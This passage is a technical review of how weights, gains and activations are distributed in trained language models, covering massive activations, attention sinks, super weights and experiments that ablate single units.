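W_ij = Σ_k s_k u_ik v_jk

Here s_k is the k-th singular value, and u_ik and v_jk are the entries for output i and input j in the corresponding singular vectors. If the singular vectors are spread over many units and no small group of terms dominates the sum, the individual weights are approximately Gaussian by the central limit theorem, whatever the distribution of the singular values.

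For example, a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix of independent weights with a standard deviation of 1 has a largest singular value of about 128. Suppose we give each row and column a random sign, then add 0.31 to every weight whose row and column signs agree and subtract 0.31 from the rest. The standard deviation rises by only 5%, and the histogram still looks Gaussian, but the matrix now has one direction with a singular value of about 1,280, ten times larger than any other. All 4,096 units take part in this direction equally, so looking for unusual weights or units would not reveal it.

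Conversely, a single huge weight can fail to show up in the spectrum. According to random-matrix theory, one extra weight in this matrix produces a separate singular value only if it exceeds √4096, or 64, standard deviations. That is about 25 times the 99th percentile, a ratio that the largest weight in a typical layer reaches in only one of the models Ding measured, OLMo-1-7B. A search for super weights and a spectral analysis can therefore give completely different results for the same matrix without either being wrong.

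Together, the two kinds of measurement suggest that much of the effect of training is in how the weights are arranged. The distribution of individual feed-forward weights is almost the same before and after training, but the spectrum of the weight matrix changes. Even so, Thamm and colleagues reported in 2022 that the bulk of the singular values in trained networks is close to what random-matrix theory predicts, with departures at the edges of the spectrum. The few directions with large singular values may be important, but each is a combination of units, so they don't identify individual units to study.

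It is also hard to tell whether the tail of a spectrum is a power law. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has almost 17 million weights but only 4,096 eigenvalues, of which perhaps a few hundred are in the tail. Clauset and colleagues could not rule out a power law for samples of 100 values drawn from a lognormal. Their test also assumes independent values, but the eigenvalues of a matrix tend to be more evenly spaced than independent values would be. The fitted exponent can also depend on where the analyst chooses to start the tail. The exponent is still a convenient summary of how much the largest directions stand out, but it is poor evidence for a power law over a lognormal.

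## Measurements of gain and activation in trained networks

The "gain" of a unit in a trained network could refer to at least four quantities, although the proposal to study high-gain units assumes that each unit has a definite gain. Rewriting the network's weights can change three of these quantities while leaving its behaviour exactly the same, so a ranking of units by any of those three is partly arbitrary.

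### Four definitions of gain

The slope of the activation function is the most direct counterpart of a neuron's gain. A ReLU unit has a slope of 1 when its input is positive and 0 when it is negative, so its average slope over many inputs is the fraction of inputs on which it fires. GELU and SiLU, smoother functions that are common in language models, never have a slope above about 1.13, so gain in this sense cannot have a heavy tail with any of these three functions.

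An analyst could instead use the norm of the unit's incoming or outgoing weights, the normalisation scale that multiplies it, or the derivative of the network's output with respect to its activation. Suppose a ReLU unit has incoming weights 3 and 4, no bias and one outgoing weight of 2, and both inputs are 1. The analyst then multiplies the incoming weights by 10 and divides the outgoing weight by 10.

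| Quantity | Original | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|
| Norm of the incoming weights | 5 | 50 |
| Activation | 7 | 70 |
| Outgoing weight | 2 | 0.2 |
| Derivative of the output with respect to the activation | 2 | 0.2 |
| Incoming norm × outgoing norm | 10 | 10 |
| Output | 14 | 14 |

Multiplying a ReLU unit's input weights and bias by 10 and dividing its output weights by 10 leaves the network's output the same for every input, because ReLU(10z) = 10 ReLU(z). Only combinations such as the product of the input and output weight norms, or the activation times the derivative with respect to it, stay the same. A similar change is possible in models whose hidden units multiply two weighted sums, because one of those sums doesn't pass through the activation function.

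The normalisation scale is arbitrary too. Each token in a language model has a hidden state, a running vector to which every layer adds its result. Most current models normalise this vector before each attention or feed-forward part. RMSNorm divides it by its root-mean-square and multiplies each coordinate i by a learned scale γ_i, so output k of the next matrix is

Σ_i W_ki γ_i x_i / rms(x).

Only the product W_ki γ_i affects the result, so one can multiply each scale γ_i into column i of W and set the scales to 1. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) leaves the scale out of its equations for this reason.

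With the scales folded away, RMSNorm depends only on the length of the hidden state, so the hidden state can be rotated without changing the model's output if the surrounding matrices are adjusted to compensate. *QuaRot* (Ashkboos, Mohtashami and colleagues, 2024) uses such a rotation to remove the outliers. In a hidden state of 4,096 coordinates, for example, a suitable rotation turns a single value of 2,560 into a value of 40 in every coordinate. The coordinates of the hidden state therefore have no natural axes, and their scale is arbitrary. The hidden units inside a feed-forward part also have an arbitrary scale, but they do have natural axes, because the activation function acts on each unit separately.

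A cortical neuron's gain, by contrast, has physical units. Scheler's formula allows the same rescaling as the ReLU unit, because a neuron with ten times the gain and a tenth of the synaptic strength and inhibition would fire at the same rate. But an experimenter can tell the two neurons apart by injecting current into them, whereas no measurement of a trained network could show which of two equivalent sets of weights is the right one.

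### Normalisation scales, weight norms and derivatives

Normalisation scales are the easiest gains to look up because each is a single stored number. In *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks*, Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that the scales were far below average on coordinates of the hidden state that stay large for most tokens, for example 0.006 against a mean of about 1. With a scale of 0.006, a coordinate 100 times larger than neighbours with average scales would be smaller than them after scaling. These coordinates would therefore appear at opposite ends of rankings by activation and by normalisation scale.

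The opposite pattern occurs in BERT, an older language model. According to *Training Transformers with 4-bit Integers* (2023), *Outlier Suppression* found that BERT's LayerNorm amplifies outliers and proposed moving its scale into the weights that follow. BERT normalises the hidden state after adding each layer's output, which may explain the difference. No published work seems to have fitted lognormal and competing distributions to normalisation scales.

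For weight norms, the near-Gaussian feed-forward matrices that Ding measured leave little room for variation between typical units, apart from the nearly silent ones in some Qwen models. Sun and colleagues used a measure that rescaling a hidden unit doesn't affect. For each coordinate k of the hidden state, they combined the three feed-forward matrices into

U_k = Σ_i W_down(k,i) w_gate(i) w_up(i)ᵀ,

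where the sum runs over the hidden units, w_gate(i) and w_up(i) are the two sets of incoming weights of unit i, and W_down(k,i) is its outgoing weight to coordinate k. In LLaMA-2-7B, a few coordinates had a much larger U_k than the rest, and only in a few layers. These were the coordinates that carry the model's massive activations. A suitable measure of gain, calculated from the weights alone, can therefore pick out exceptional units. Again, nobody appears to have tested whether such norms are lognormal across units.

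*Neuron Empirical Gradient* (2024) covers the fourth definition by plotting histograms of the derivative of the output with respect to each neuron in seven language models from the BERT and LLaMA-2 families. Positive and negative derivatives cancelled on average, and their magnitudes were much smaller in LLaMA-2 than in BERT. The paper attributes the difference to BERT's smaller size, which gives each neuron more influence. Since the derivative depends on the scale of the activation, part of the difference could come from the two families having activations of different sizes. Multiplying each derivative by the neuron's typical activation would remove that ambiguity. The paper does not compare lognormal and other fits to the histograms.

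### How often units fire

Firing frequency avoids the problem of scale, because multiplying a ReLU unit's incoming weights by 10 doesn't change which inputs make it fire. It is also the closest match to a neuron's average firing rate. Voita and colleagues reported in 2023 that in some layers of OPT-66B, a language model with ReLU units, more than 70% of units never fired on a large and varied collection of text. Levenstein and Okun estimated that only about 15% of neurons in mouse barrel cortex are nearly silent.

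The distribution of average activations across units is easy to confuse with the distribution of one unit's activations across inputs. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) tests whether the activations of single neurons in GPT-2 and Llama are close to normal. Even if every neuron's activations are close to normal, the neurons' averages could still be lognormal. No one seems to have compared lognormal and gamma fits to the average activations of a language model's units, as Levenstein and Okun did for biological neurons.

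More evidence is available for sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that learn to rewrite a model's hidden state as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary. Researchers call these entries features and hope that each corresponds to a recognisable concept. A feature fires on a token if the autoencoder uses it for that token.

*Empirical Evaluation of Progressive Coding for Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) ranked the features of three autoencoders by how often they fired on 100,000 tokens. In the middle of the ranking, frequency fell roughly as a power of rank, with exponents between −1.00 and −1.20, but the rarest features fired less often than the power law predicted. Mean squared activation followed a similar pattern, with exponents from −1.03 to −1.27.

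If the features' firing frequencies fell with rank as a power law with exponent −1.1, firing would be very unequal. With 10,000 features and about 48 firing on a typical token, the top seven would have to fire on every token, since a frequency cannot exceed 1. The top 1% would account for about half of all firing and the top 10% for about 80%. Under the gamma distribution that Levenstein and Okun fitted to barrel cortex, those shares are about 10% and 49%.

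The evidence for a power law is weak. The fits have an R² of only 0.87 to 0.89 for frequency and 0.74 to 0.86 for squared activation, and a lognormal would also bend downwards on such a plot. Sampling could exaggerate the bend, since a feature that fires once per 100,000 tokens on average would be missing from more than a third of 100,000-token samples. The published results don't include a lognormal fit.

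The skew may also come from the text instead of the network, since a feature for a rare topic fires rarely however the network learned it. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark that tests autoencoders on artificial data, draws firing frequencies from a power law by default because the frequencies of concepts in natural data follow one.

Such assumptions can look like measurements when other papers repeat them. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) builds its theory on power-law frequencies. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) draws the strength of each active feature from a lognormal with σ = 0.25, while *SynthSAEBench* uses a Gaussian with negative values set to zero, but neither choice is evidence about real networks. The lognormal is also close to a normal distribution, since its σ* is only 1.28.

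The type of autoencoder also affects the result. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) finds that only 0.02% to 0.04% of features in a typical autoencoder fire on more than 90% of inputs, but 10.18% do in the most extreme case, an autoencoder trained on a Pythia model. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) finds that features shared by its autoencoders and a standard one fired on a median of at least 2.5% of tokens, compared with 0.8% to 1.0% for features that only its own autoencoders found. Different autoencoders therefore agree more on common features than on rare ones, which makes the lower end of any frequency distribution especially uncertain.

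### Outlier features and massive activations

The most extreme values in a language model are in its hidden state. In 2021, Timkey and van Schijndel first reported coordinates with extremely large activations in GPT-2, according to *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026). These activations then caused problems for engineers trying to store activations in 8 bits. The usual method divides the range of values into equal steps, so a single huge value makes the steps too coarse for everything else.

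In *LLM.int8()*, Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues (2022) defined an outlier feature as a coordinate whose activation reaches 6.0 in at least 25% of layers and for at least 6% of tokens. ("Feature" has a different meaning in work on sparse autoencoders.) Outlier features were up to 20 times larger than other coordinates. In models with about 6.7 billion weights, they appeared in every layer and affected 75% of token positions. A sequence of 2,048 tokens contained about 150,000 outlier values, all in the same six coordinates.

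Massive activations are larger and much rarer than outlier features. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) defines them as activations above 100 and at least about 1,000 times the median of their hidden state. In LLaMA-2-7B, they occur only in coordinates 1415 and 2533, and only on the first token and the first full stop or line break. A short text therefore has at most four of them among about 40,000 activations. They appear abruptly in the second layer and stay nearly constant until layer 30. Neither coordinate is among the model's ten outlier features.

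The table compares the measured activations of LLaMA-2-7B with those expected among 40,000 values under a half-normal distribution with the same median, and under a lognormal distribution with the same median and 90th percentile.

| Position in the ranking | Measured | Half-normal | Lognormal (σ* = 2.4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Top 10% | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Top 1% | 1.1 | 0.8 | 1.5 |
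| 100th largest | 10.6 | 0.9 | 2.2 |
| 10th largest | 45.7 | 1.1 | 4.0 |
| Largest | 2,622 | 1.3 | 6.5 |

The published figures are rounded, so the comparison is rough for the body of the distribution. The fitted width of 2.4 is close to that of cortical firing rates, but the same method would give 2.0 for Gaussian activations. The largest value the lognormal predicts is too small by a factor of about 400. The tail also includes more than the massive activations, since around a hundred values are about 50 times the median or more.

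The largest activations also vary least with the input, relative to their size. Across 100 texts, the largest activation in LLaMA-2-7B averaged 2,557 with a standard deviation of 141, or about 6%. In LLaMA-2-13B, the variation was only 1%. Sun and colleagues (2024) concluded that massive activations act as fixed biases, which the model adds regardless of the text. Setting them to zero badly damages these models, while fixing them at their average values does almost no harm. Fast-firing neurons also change least in proportion to their usual rate, but they still respond to what the animal is doing.

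Newer models vary too much for a single distribution of activations to describe them all. *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models* (Chen, Tian and colleagues, 2026) compares 24 models from eight families on the same 5,000 texts. Twenty of them had activations that met the definition of massive. The largest activation ranged from 122 in the smallest Qwen3.5 model to 696,320 in Gemma 3 27B. It usually grew with model size within a family, but differed much more between families. In two mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their feed-forward weights for each token, it was 14 and 23 times smaller than in ordinary models of similar total size. In a third family, Ling-mini, quadrupling the training data raised it by only a third.

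Two teams report conflicting results on massive activations in gpt-oss, an open model from OpenAI with a built-in alternative to attention sinks. Qiu and colleagues (2026) found none on ordinary tokens, but Chen and colleagues measured a peak activation of 43,008 in the 20-billion-weight version. The teams may have used different versions of the model or treated the start of the text differently.

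### From massive activations to attention sinks

An attention sink is a token that receives a large share of attention regardless of its meaning, most often the first token of the text. The softmax function makes each head's attention weights add up to 1, so a head must attend to something even when no token is relevant. In *From Attention to Activation*, Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024) found that the first token receives 52% of all attention in GPT-2 Medium.

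Sun and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one that named massive activations, traced how the two phenomena are connected. The first token can attend only to itself, so early attention layers apply the same fixed transformation to it in every text. This turns its hidden state towards a direction s. A feed-forward block then produces an output of about λ(s·h)² in each affected coordinate, where h is the normalised hidden state and λ is a very large number that differs between coordinates. Over 98% of tokens in the vocabulary produce massive activations when placed first, but they rarely do so later in a text.

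This explains why the affected coordinates become large together and keep nearly the same ratio. It also shows that their gain depends on the input, because the slope of λ(s·h)² is proportional to s·h. An input at right angles to s gets almost no amplification. These units have high gain for a few tokens and very little for the rest.

Normalisation then makes the first token's vector almost the same in every text, so attention heads can learn to use it as a default target. In LLaMA-2-7B, this token's hidden state has activations of 2,557 and −1,507, which give it a length of about 2,970. RMSNorm rescales the length to √4096, or 64, so the two large values become about 55 and −32. A typical value of 0.2 becomes 0.004, about 150 times smaller than it would be on an ordinary token, which removes nearly everything specific to the token.

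The order in which massive activations and attention sinks appear supports this account. *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning* (2026) reports that the activations appear two layers before the sinks in GPT-2, one layer before them in Pythia, and in the same layer in Llama. But each can exist without the other. When Sun et al. (2026) trained a model only on predictions with at least 1,024 tokens of preceding text, its share of attention sinks fell from 46% to between 8% and 13%, while its largest activation grew tenfold to about 40,000.

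### Softmax, Adam and normalisation as causes

Kaul and colleagues tested two possible causes by changing each separately. They added 1 to the denominator of softmax, so that a head's attention weights can add up to less than 1. They also replaced the standard optimiser, Adam, with OrthoAdam. Adam divides each weight's gradient by a running estimate of its recent size, so its steps depend on the network's coordinates, whereas ordinary gradient descent would take equivalent steps in any rotated set of coordinates. OrthoAdam randomly rotates the gradients, calculates Adam's step and rotates the step back.

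Kurtosis across the coordinates of the hidden state, which is 3 for a Gaussian, served as the measure of outliers. In a GPT-2 model with 130 million weights, training with the standard softmax and Adam gave a kurtosis of 515 on the first token and 142 on the others. Changing only the softmax gave 175 on the first token and 144 on the others, while replacing only Adam with OrthoAdam gave 446 and 20. Both changes together gave 10 and 7. Softmax therefore accounts for much of the excess on the first token, and Adam for most of the outliers elsewhere. Perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token, stayed between 22.7 and 23.1 in all four models (lower is better).

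OrthoAdam alone isn't enough to remove the outliers. All four of those models also used a single normalisation scale for the whole hidden state instead of one per coordinate. In shorter training runs, combining OrthoAdam, the single scale and a modified softmax gave a kurtosis of 3.0. Restoring the ordinary softmax raised it to 323, and restoring separate normalisation scales raised it to 381, with little change in perplexity. Plain gradient descent with momentum also nearly eliminated the outliers and reached a good perplexity, but needed eight times as many steps.

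Results with other optimisers support the view that Adam's coordinates contribute to outliers. *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Neural Network Training* (2024) used SOAP, which also applies its updates in rotated coordinates. Switching a standard transformer from the default recipe to a revised one that included SOAP lowered its kurtosis from 25.6 to 5.1 and its perplexity from 16.0 to 14.8. *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training* used another optimiser, Muon, to train a model with 1.4 billion weights on a trillion tokens. That model was much easier to compress to four bits than a comparison model trained with Adam. The method also changed the architecture, as *Survey of Optimizers* (2026) points out, so Muon may explain only part of the difference. Changing the optimiser for fine-tuning has less effect. *Advancing Model Refinement* (2026) compared Muon with Adam at that stage and found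 only small differences in activation kurtosis, which did not always favour Muon.

The role of weight decay is less clear. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) attributes the growth of massive activations to weight decay, but when Sun et al. (2026) turned weight decay off, the largest activation rose from 3,818 to 12,275.

Some researchers look for the cause of massive activations in the gradients during training. *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks* (2026) argues that attention sinks concentrate gradients on a few tokens and that massive activations limit those gradients. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* describes a supporting test in which weakening the gradients that pass through attention's value vectors suppressed massive activations but left the sinks in place. This explanation is compatible with massive activations appearing in earlier layers than sinks, because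 gradients travel backwards through the network.

### Training without outliers

Several teams have trained models without massive activations, usually with no loss of performance. The table shows their main results. Some teams average the largest activation over layers and others don't, so the values are comparable only within a row.

| Study | Change | Model size | Largest activation | Perplexity |
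|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaul and colleagues | OrthoAdam and new softmax | 1.4 billion | 56,798 → 182 | 13.4 → 13.3 |
| Sun and colleagues (2026) | Extra normalisation of each part's output | 7 billion | 3,818 → 520 | 10.1 → 9.8 |
| Sun and colleagues (2026) | Dynamic Tanh instead of normalisation | 7 billion | 3,818 → 153 | 10.1 → 10.0 |
| Qiu and colleagues (2026) | Dynamic Tanh instead of normalisation | 2 billion | 6,000 → 73 | 7.1 → 9.2 |
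| Qiu and colleagues (2026) | Gates after attention and normalisation | 2 billion | 6,000 → 430 | 7.1 → 7.0 |

Gates have the most supporting evidence. In *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) multiplied the output of each attention head by learned values between 0 and 1 that depend on the current token. The gate can reduce a head's output when nothing relevant is available to attend to, which removes the need for a sink. In a mixture-of-experts model with 15 billion weights, the first token's share of attention fell from 46.7% to 4.8%, and the largest activation, averaged over layers, fell from 1,053 to 94. Perplexity improved from 6.03 to 5.76, and the score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, rose from 58.8 to 60.8.

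The improvement came from more than the added weights. Using a single gate value per head added only 1.6 million weights and lowered perplexity to 5.79, while using extra attention heads added 201 million weights and lowered it only to 5.95.

Dynamic Tanh squashes each coordinate separately, so a large value in one coordinate can't shrink the others. The 2026 Sun team found that it worked as well as normalisation, while Qiu and colleagues found that it made the model much worse. The learning rate may explain the difference. In the Qiu experiments, the version without gates trained successfully only at the lowest rate tested, 0.0005, against 0.0043 for the standard model. The Sun team's standard model used a rate of 0.0003, which is lower still. Normalisation and the outliers that depend on it may therefore matter mainly for fast training.

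When Qiu and colleagues (2026) capped activations at 100 in an otherwise standard model, training failed, and a cap of 1,000 made the final loss slightly worse. The model needs some way to switch off a head or shrink the rest of a hidden state, and under standard training, outlier activations do this. Other optimisers and architectures can remove these outliers without hurting performance, so the computation doesn't require them, though a model that already has them may depend on them.

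The same team also moved outliers from the activations into the parameters by multiplying each coordinate by a learned number just before normalisation, so that a modest activation could have the effect of a huge one. In a model with gated attention, this reduced the largest activation from 2,800 to 640, and the loss fell slightly, from 1.957 to 1.954. The outlier coordinates would stand out much less in a ranking by activation after this change, although according to the team they still serve the same function.

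## Experiments that remove, change or stimulate single weights and units

Removing one weight out of several billion can leave a language model unable to write a sensible sentence. This is the best experimental support for studying a few exceptional parts of a network first. However, the largest weights and the most selective units often don't have the largest effects. In language models, many of the indispensable parts also seem to belong to the mechanism that produces massive activations.

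### One weight against 7,000

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, set a single weight of Llama-7B to zero. The model's average accuracy on seven standard tasks fell from 70.1% to 35.1%, about the level of guessing, and its perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 5.67 to 1,211. As a control, they kept this weight and removed the 7,000 largest other weights, some of which were larger. Accuracy fell only to 69.2% and perplexity rose only to 6.08. Removing the one weight increased the loss (the logarithm of perplexity) about 77 times as much as removing the other 7,000 together.

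A weight's size is a poor guide here because its effect also depends on its input. A weight of 1 with a typical input of 0.1 adds 0.1 to the result, while a weight of 0.5 with an input of 1,000 adds 500. Yu and colleagues therefore search for super weights by running one prompt through the model and looking for a layer where both the input and the output of the last feed-forward matrix contain a huge value. The positions of the input and output values give the super weight's column and row, respectively. They found between one and six super weights in each model. The one in LLaMA-2-7B writes to coordinate 2533, one of the two coordinates with massive activations.

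Removing the super weight of Llama-7B shrank the model's massive activation by 75%. To test whether this explained the damage, Yu and colleagues removed the weight but restored the activation to its original value. Average accuracy rose from 35.1% to 50.1%, which they describe as recovering about 42% of the lost accuracy. That figure may be too high, because two of the seven restored scores match the original model's to two decimal places, which suggests a copying error. Without those two tasks, the recovery is about 31%. Perplexity fell only to 721, which reverses about a tenth of the increase in cross-entropy loss. The massive activation therefore accounts for only part of the super weight's effect.

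Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, repeated the experiment on ten models. In five of them, removing the weights that Yu's team had listed raised perplexity by a factor of at least 370. In the other five, they instead removed two of each model's largest weights, and perplexity hardly changed. The largest weights in Qwen2.5-1.5B, one of the unaffected models, were 1.20, compared with 0.83 in OLMo-1B, where perplexity rose sharply.

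Subramanian and colleagues conclude that super weights are not universal. But they used a different search method, ranking by size, on the second group of five models, so the experiment shows only that this method didn't find super weights there. Searching those five models for spikes would show whether they have super weights. In OLMo-1B, the same nine weights produced the largest spikes in all 1,000 text samples.

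### Setting massive activations to zero or to their mean

Setting an activation to zero removes both its average value and any information in its variation, while setting it to its mean removes only the variation. In 2024, Sun and colleagues compared the two interventions and concluded that massive activations act as fixed biases.

One experiment changed at most four activations per text in LLaMA-2-7B, in the layer where these activations first appear. Setting them to zero made perplexity too large to compute and lowered average accuracy on five tasks from 68.95% to 36.75%. Setting them to their means left accuracy at 68.94%. In LLaMA-2-13B, perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 4.88 to 5,729 when the activations were set to zero and stayed at 4.88 when they were set to their means. The experiment did not change the positions of these activations, which might still carry information about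 the text, since one of the positions in LLaMA-2-7B is the first full stop or line break.

The control experiment, which set the same number of median-sized activations to zero, had no effect. This control is weak because a median activation in this model is about 0.2, so zeroing it barely changes the hidden state, while zeroing a massive activation changes it by more than 2,000. A fairer control would change ordinary activations by the same amount.

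Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) repeated the test on many more models in *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*. Setting massive activations to their means was harmless in almost all of them, but the effect of setting them to zero varied greatly from model to model.

| Model | Perplexity on Wikipedia text | After setting massive activations to zero |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | 6.40 | 2.8 × 10²⁴ |
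| Mistral-7B | 4.99 | 26,200,000 |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 7.26 | 18,441 |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 9.07 | 6,249 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 6.88 | 172 |
| Falcon-7B | 10.89 | 110 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 6.38 | 7.09 |
| Falcon-2-11B | 4.91 | 5.28 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 5.49 | 5.52 |

Even among massive activations, an activation's size does not predict its importance. The massive activations in the Gemma-3 models exceed 65,000, the limit of the usual 16-bit number format, yet removing them from the 12-billion-weight version raised perplexity by less than 1%. The largest activation in LLaMA-2-7B is only about 2,600, but removing it and the other massive activations makes the model's performance collapse.

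Subramanian's team found no effect from removing the largest weights in five models, including two in the table, LLaMA-3.2-1B and LLaMA-3.2-3B. Both clearly depend on a few outliers, so ranking their weights by size missed important ones.

Removal may have seemed harmless in some models because Owen and colleagues removed the massive activations only where they first appeared, and later layers could have rebuilt them. In Falcon-2-11B, for example, the largest activation grows in several steps through the middle layers. The team noticed that removal tended weakly to do more harm in models where massive activations appear abruptly and then stay constant, which would fit this explanation. Removing the activations again after every layer would test it.

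Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026) report in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* that a single coordinate in the input to one feed-forward block controls whether a token develops massive activations. Once this coordinate is extreme enough, the block's quadratic amplification dominates, and its output becomes a mixture of a few columns of its last weight matrix that already have the pattern of a massive activation. A search for only the largest outputs would find the amplified coordinates but could miss the input coordinate that triggers them.

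### Normalisation scales in BERT

Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues (2021), in *BERT Busters*, found similar fragility in an older family of models by disabling normalisation scales. Each coordinate of BERT's hidden state has a scale and a bias (a constant added after scaling) at the end of every layer. The team looked for coordinates whose scale and bias were both at least three standard deviations from the mean in at least half of the layers, and found two in BERT-base, the standard version.

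Setting the two coordinates' scales and biases to zero in all 12 layers changed only 48 numbers but raised the model's loss from 2.30 to 4.53 (perplexity from 10 to 93). When two coordinates were chosen at random instead, the loss averaged 2.31 over 1,000 draws. In RoBERTa, a related model, the loss rose even more, from 1.99 to 7.85.

The study also tested selection by size alone. Disabling the 24 largest scales in BERT-base, along with their biases, raised the loss to 2.74, and disabling the 24 largest biases with their scales raised it to 3.42. Both did more damage than a random choice but less than removing the two outlier coordinates from every layer. Size therefore helped identify important coordinates, but it was much more informative when the same coordinate was unusual in many layers. Setting both the scale and bias to zero removes the coordinate completely, so the result doesn't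 depend on the arbitrary division of scale between the normalisation step and the next matrix.

Kovaleva and colleagues disabled the two coordinates in a model already trained for a task, and scores fell by 8.6 to 44.1 points. When they disabled the coordinates before that training, the final scores were only 0.7 to 2.9 points lower, so the rest of the network could compensate for most of the loss during training. They did not replace the coordinates with their means, so the experiment can't show whether the coordinates supply a constant bias or carry information about the input.

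### A handful of units in current models

Two recent studies searched for small sets of units that current models can't function without. Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, ranked units by what is in effect their gain. They added random noise to the model's input 100 times and averaged the absolute change in each unit's activation. They then set the highest-ranked units to zero one after another until perplexity had risen at least tenfold.

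Removing between 3 and 45 units was enough to severely impair each of 21 models with 0.5 to 72 billion weights. In Gemma-7B, removing three units raised perplexity from 9.98 to about 6 × 10²¹. Three 70-billion-weight models scored zero on all seven tests of knowledge, reasoning and coding after the removals. In the same three models, removing up to 1,000 units did far less damage when they were chosen at random, by activation size or by gradient size. Of the experiments on trained networks, this one most directly supports starting with high-gain units.

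However, the noise had a standard deviation of 5, far larger than the entries of a token's input vector in most of these models, so it practically replaced the text. A unit with a massive activation on the first token would change a great deal if the noise disrupted the pattern that triggers it. The method may therefore detect massive activations efficiently rather than measure gain in general. The location of the units fits this suspicion, because most of them belong to the last feed-forward matrix, where super weights are also found.

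It is also unclear what the study counts as a unit. Its figures imply about 226 million units in Llama-3-8B, but counting the rows and columns of that model's matrices gives about 1.2 million. The higher figure may count the same unit separately for each token. If so, removing three of these units would be much the same experiment as setting three massive activations to zero.

Qin and colleagues also tested every combination of the four critical units in Llama-3.2-1B. Removing any one raised perplexity from 17.9 to at most 18.5, and removing any three raised it to at most 24.9, but removing all four raised it to about 1.6 million. Removing all four increased the loss by over 100 times the sum of the four individual increases. An analyst who tested units one at a time would therefore have dismissed all four. Kovaleva's team found a similar pattern in GPT-2. Disabling one outlier coordinate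 raised the loss only from 3.0 to 3.2, but disabling six raised perplexity more than 300-fold.

Ji, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact*, selected units by activation instead. They gave each model four prompts (general knowledge, mathematics, coding and a question in Chinese) and kept the units that were among the most active in their matrix on all four. They call the smallest set whose removal disables the model its "keystone neurons". Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct has 90 of them and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct has 1,077. Repeating the search with different prompts gave mostly the same units.

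This study has the best set of controls. The table gives accuracy after removing equal numbers of units chosen in three ways.

| Units removed | Llama: general knowledge | Llama: mathematics | Qwen: general knowledge | Qwen: mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.3% | 49.6% | 75.7% | 74.8% |
| Random | 70.6% | 48.6% | 74.5% | 68.8% |
| Largest weight norm | 67.6% | 29.5% | 45.2% | 10.8% |
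| Keystone | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Units with large weight norms matter more than random ones, but consistently high activation is a much better guide to which units matter. In the Llama model, Ji and colleagues had to remove about 144,000 random units, a tenth of the total by their count, before every score fell to zero.

A model that scores zero may still have some of its knowledge. Guessing on the multiple-choice general-knowledge test would give 25%, so a model that scores zero must be failing to produce usable answers. In Qwen3-8B, every score fell to zero, although perplexity on Wikipedia text rose only from 15.7 to 23.7. The model could still predict text fairly well but apparently couldn't produce a coherent answer.

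The two studies differ on how well high activation predicts the damage from removing a unit. Qin's team found that removing even 1,000 of the most active units did only modest damage to 70-billion-weight models. The selection method may explain part of the difference. Ji's team compared units within each matrix and required high activation on all four prompts, whereas a single ranking of the whole model could be filled with units from a few matrices with generally large activations. The models also differed in size, so running both selection methods on the same model would help.

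Ji's team also replaced the keystone units' activations with their means, and every score still fell to zero. This may not contradict the result for massive activations, because the two replacements were different. Sun's team restored the massive value to the tokens that normally have it, while Ji's team used the average over the tokens that the model generated. If Ji's team also replaced activations at the start of the prompt, that would have been nearly the same as setting any massive value on the first token to zero. The keystone set also includes units in the attention matrices, whose activations probably do need to vary from token to token.

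Mixture-of-experts models have a similar weakness. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* reports that removing three of the 6,144 experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B makes the model produce repetitive and uninformative text. An expert is a whole feed-forward block, so removing one is a much coarser intervention than removing a single unit.

### Adjusting a few weights or units

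Disabling a model is easier than usefully changing its behaviour. Yu and colleagues multiplied the super weights of several models by factors between 0 and 3 and found that a moderate increase improved accuracy slightly. Ji and colleagues multiplied the outputs of all keystone units by the same factor, and accuracy fell steeply whether that factor was above or below 1.

Fine-tuning only the keystone units on 10,000 mathematics problems worked better than fine-tuning all the weights. Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct solved 29.3% of a set of school-level problems before training, 45.0% after training all its weights, and 50.3% after training only the keystone units. In the 8-billion-weight version, training all the weights lowered the score on a harder test from 49.6% to 31.4%, while training only the keystone units raised it to 51.2%.

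The fine-tuning experiment has no control with random units, and it needs one because training randomly chosen weights can also improve accuracy. When Subramanian's team trained 4,096 randomly chosen weights in the feed-forward layers of OLMo-1B, accuracy on a set of science questions rose from 60.7% to 64.2%. Training a small part of a network may therefore help mainly because the rest stays unchanged. The poor result from training all the weights of the 8-billion-weight model also suggests that the settings were wrong for that method, which would make any alternative that changed less of the model look better by comparison.

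When Subramanian and colleagues trained the largest weights instead of random ones, accuracy fell to about 25%, the level of guessing, whether they trained 100 weights or 8,192. They call all of these super weights, but only two super weights have been identified in OLMo-1B, so almost all the weights they trained were simply large. Choosing weights by size did find ones that the model was sensitive to, but many of them changed by more than 10% during training, and one or two true super weights among them could have caused much of the damage. Training the same set without the two known super weights would test whether those two were responsible.

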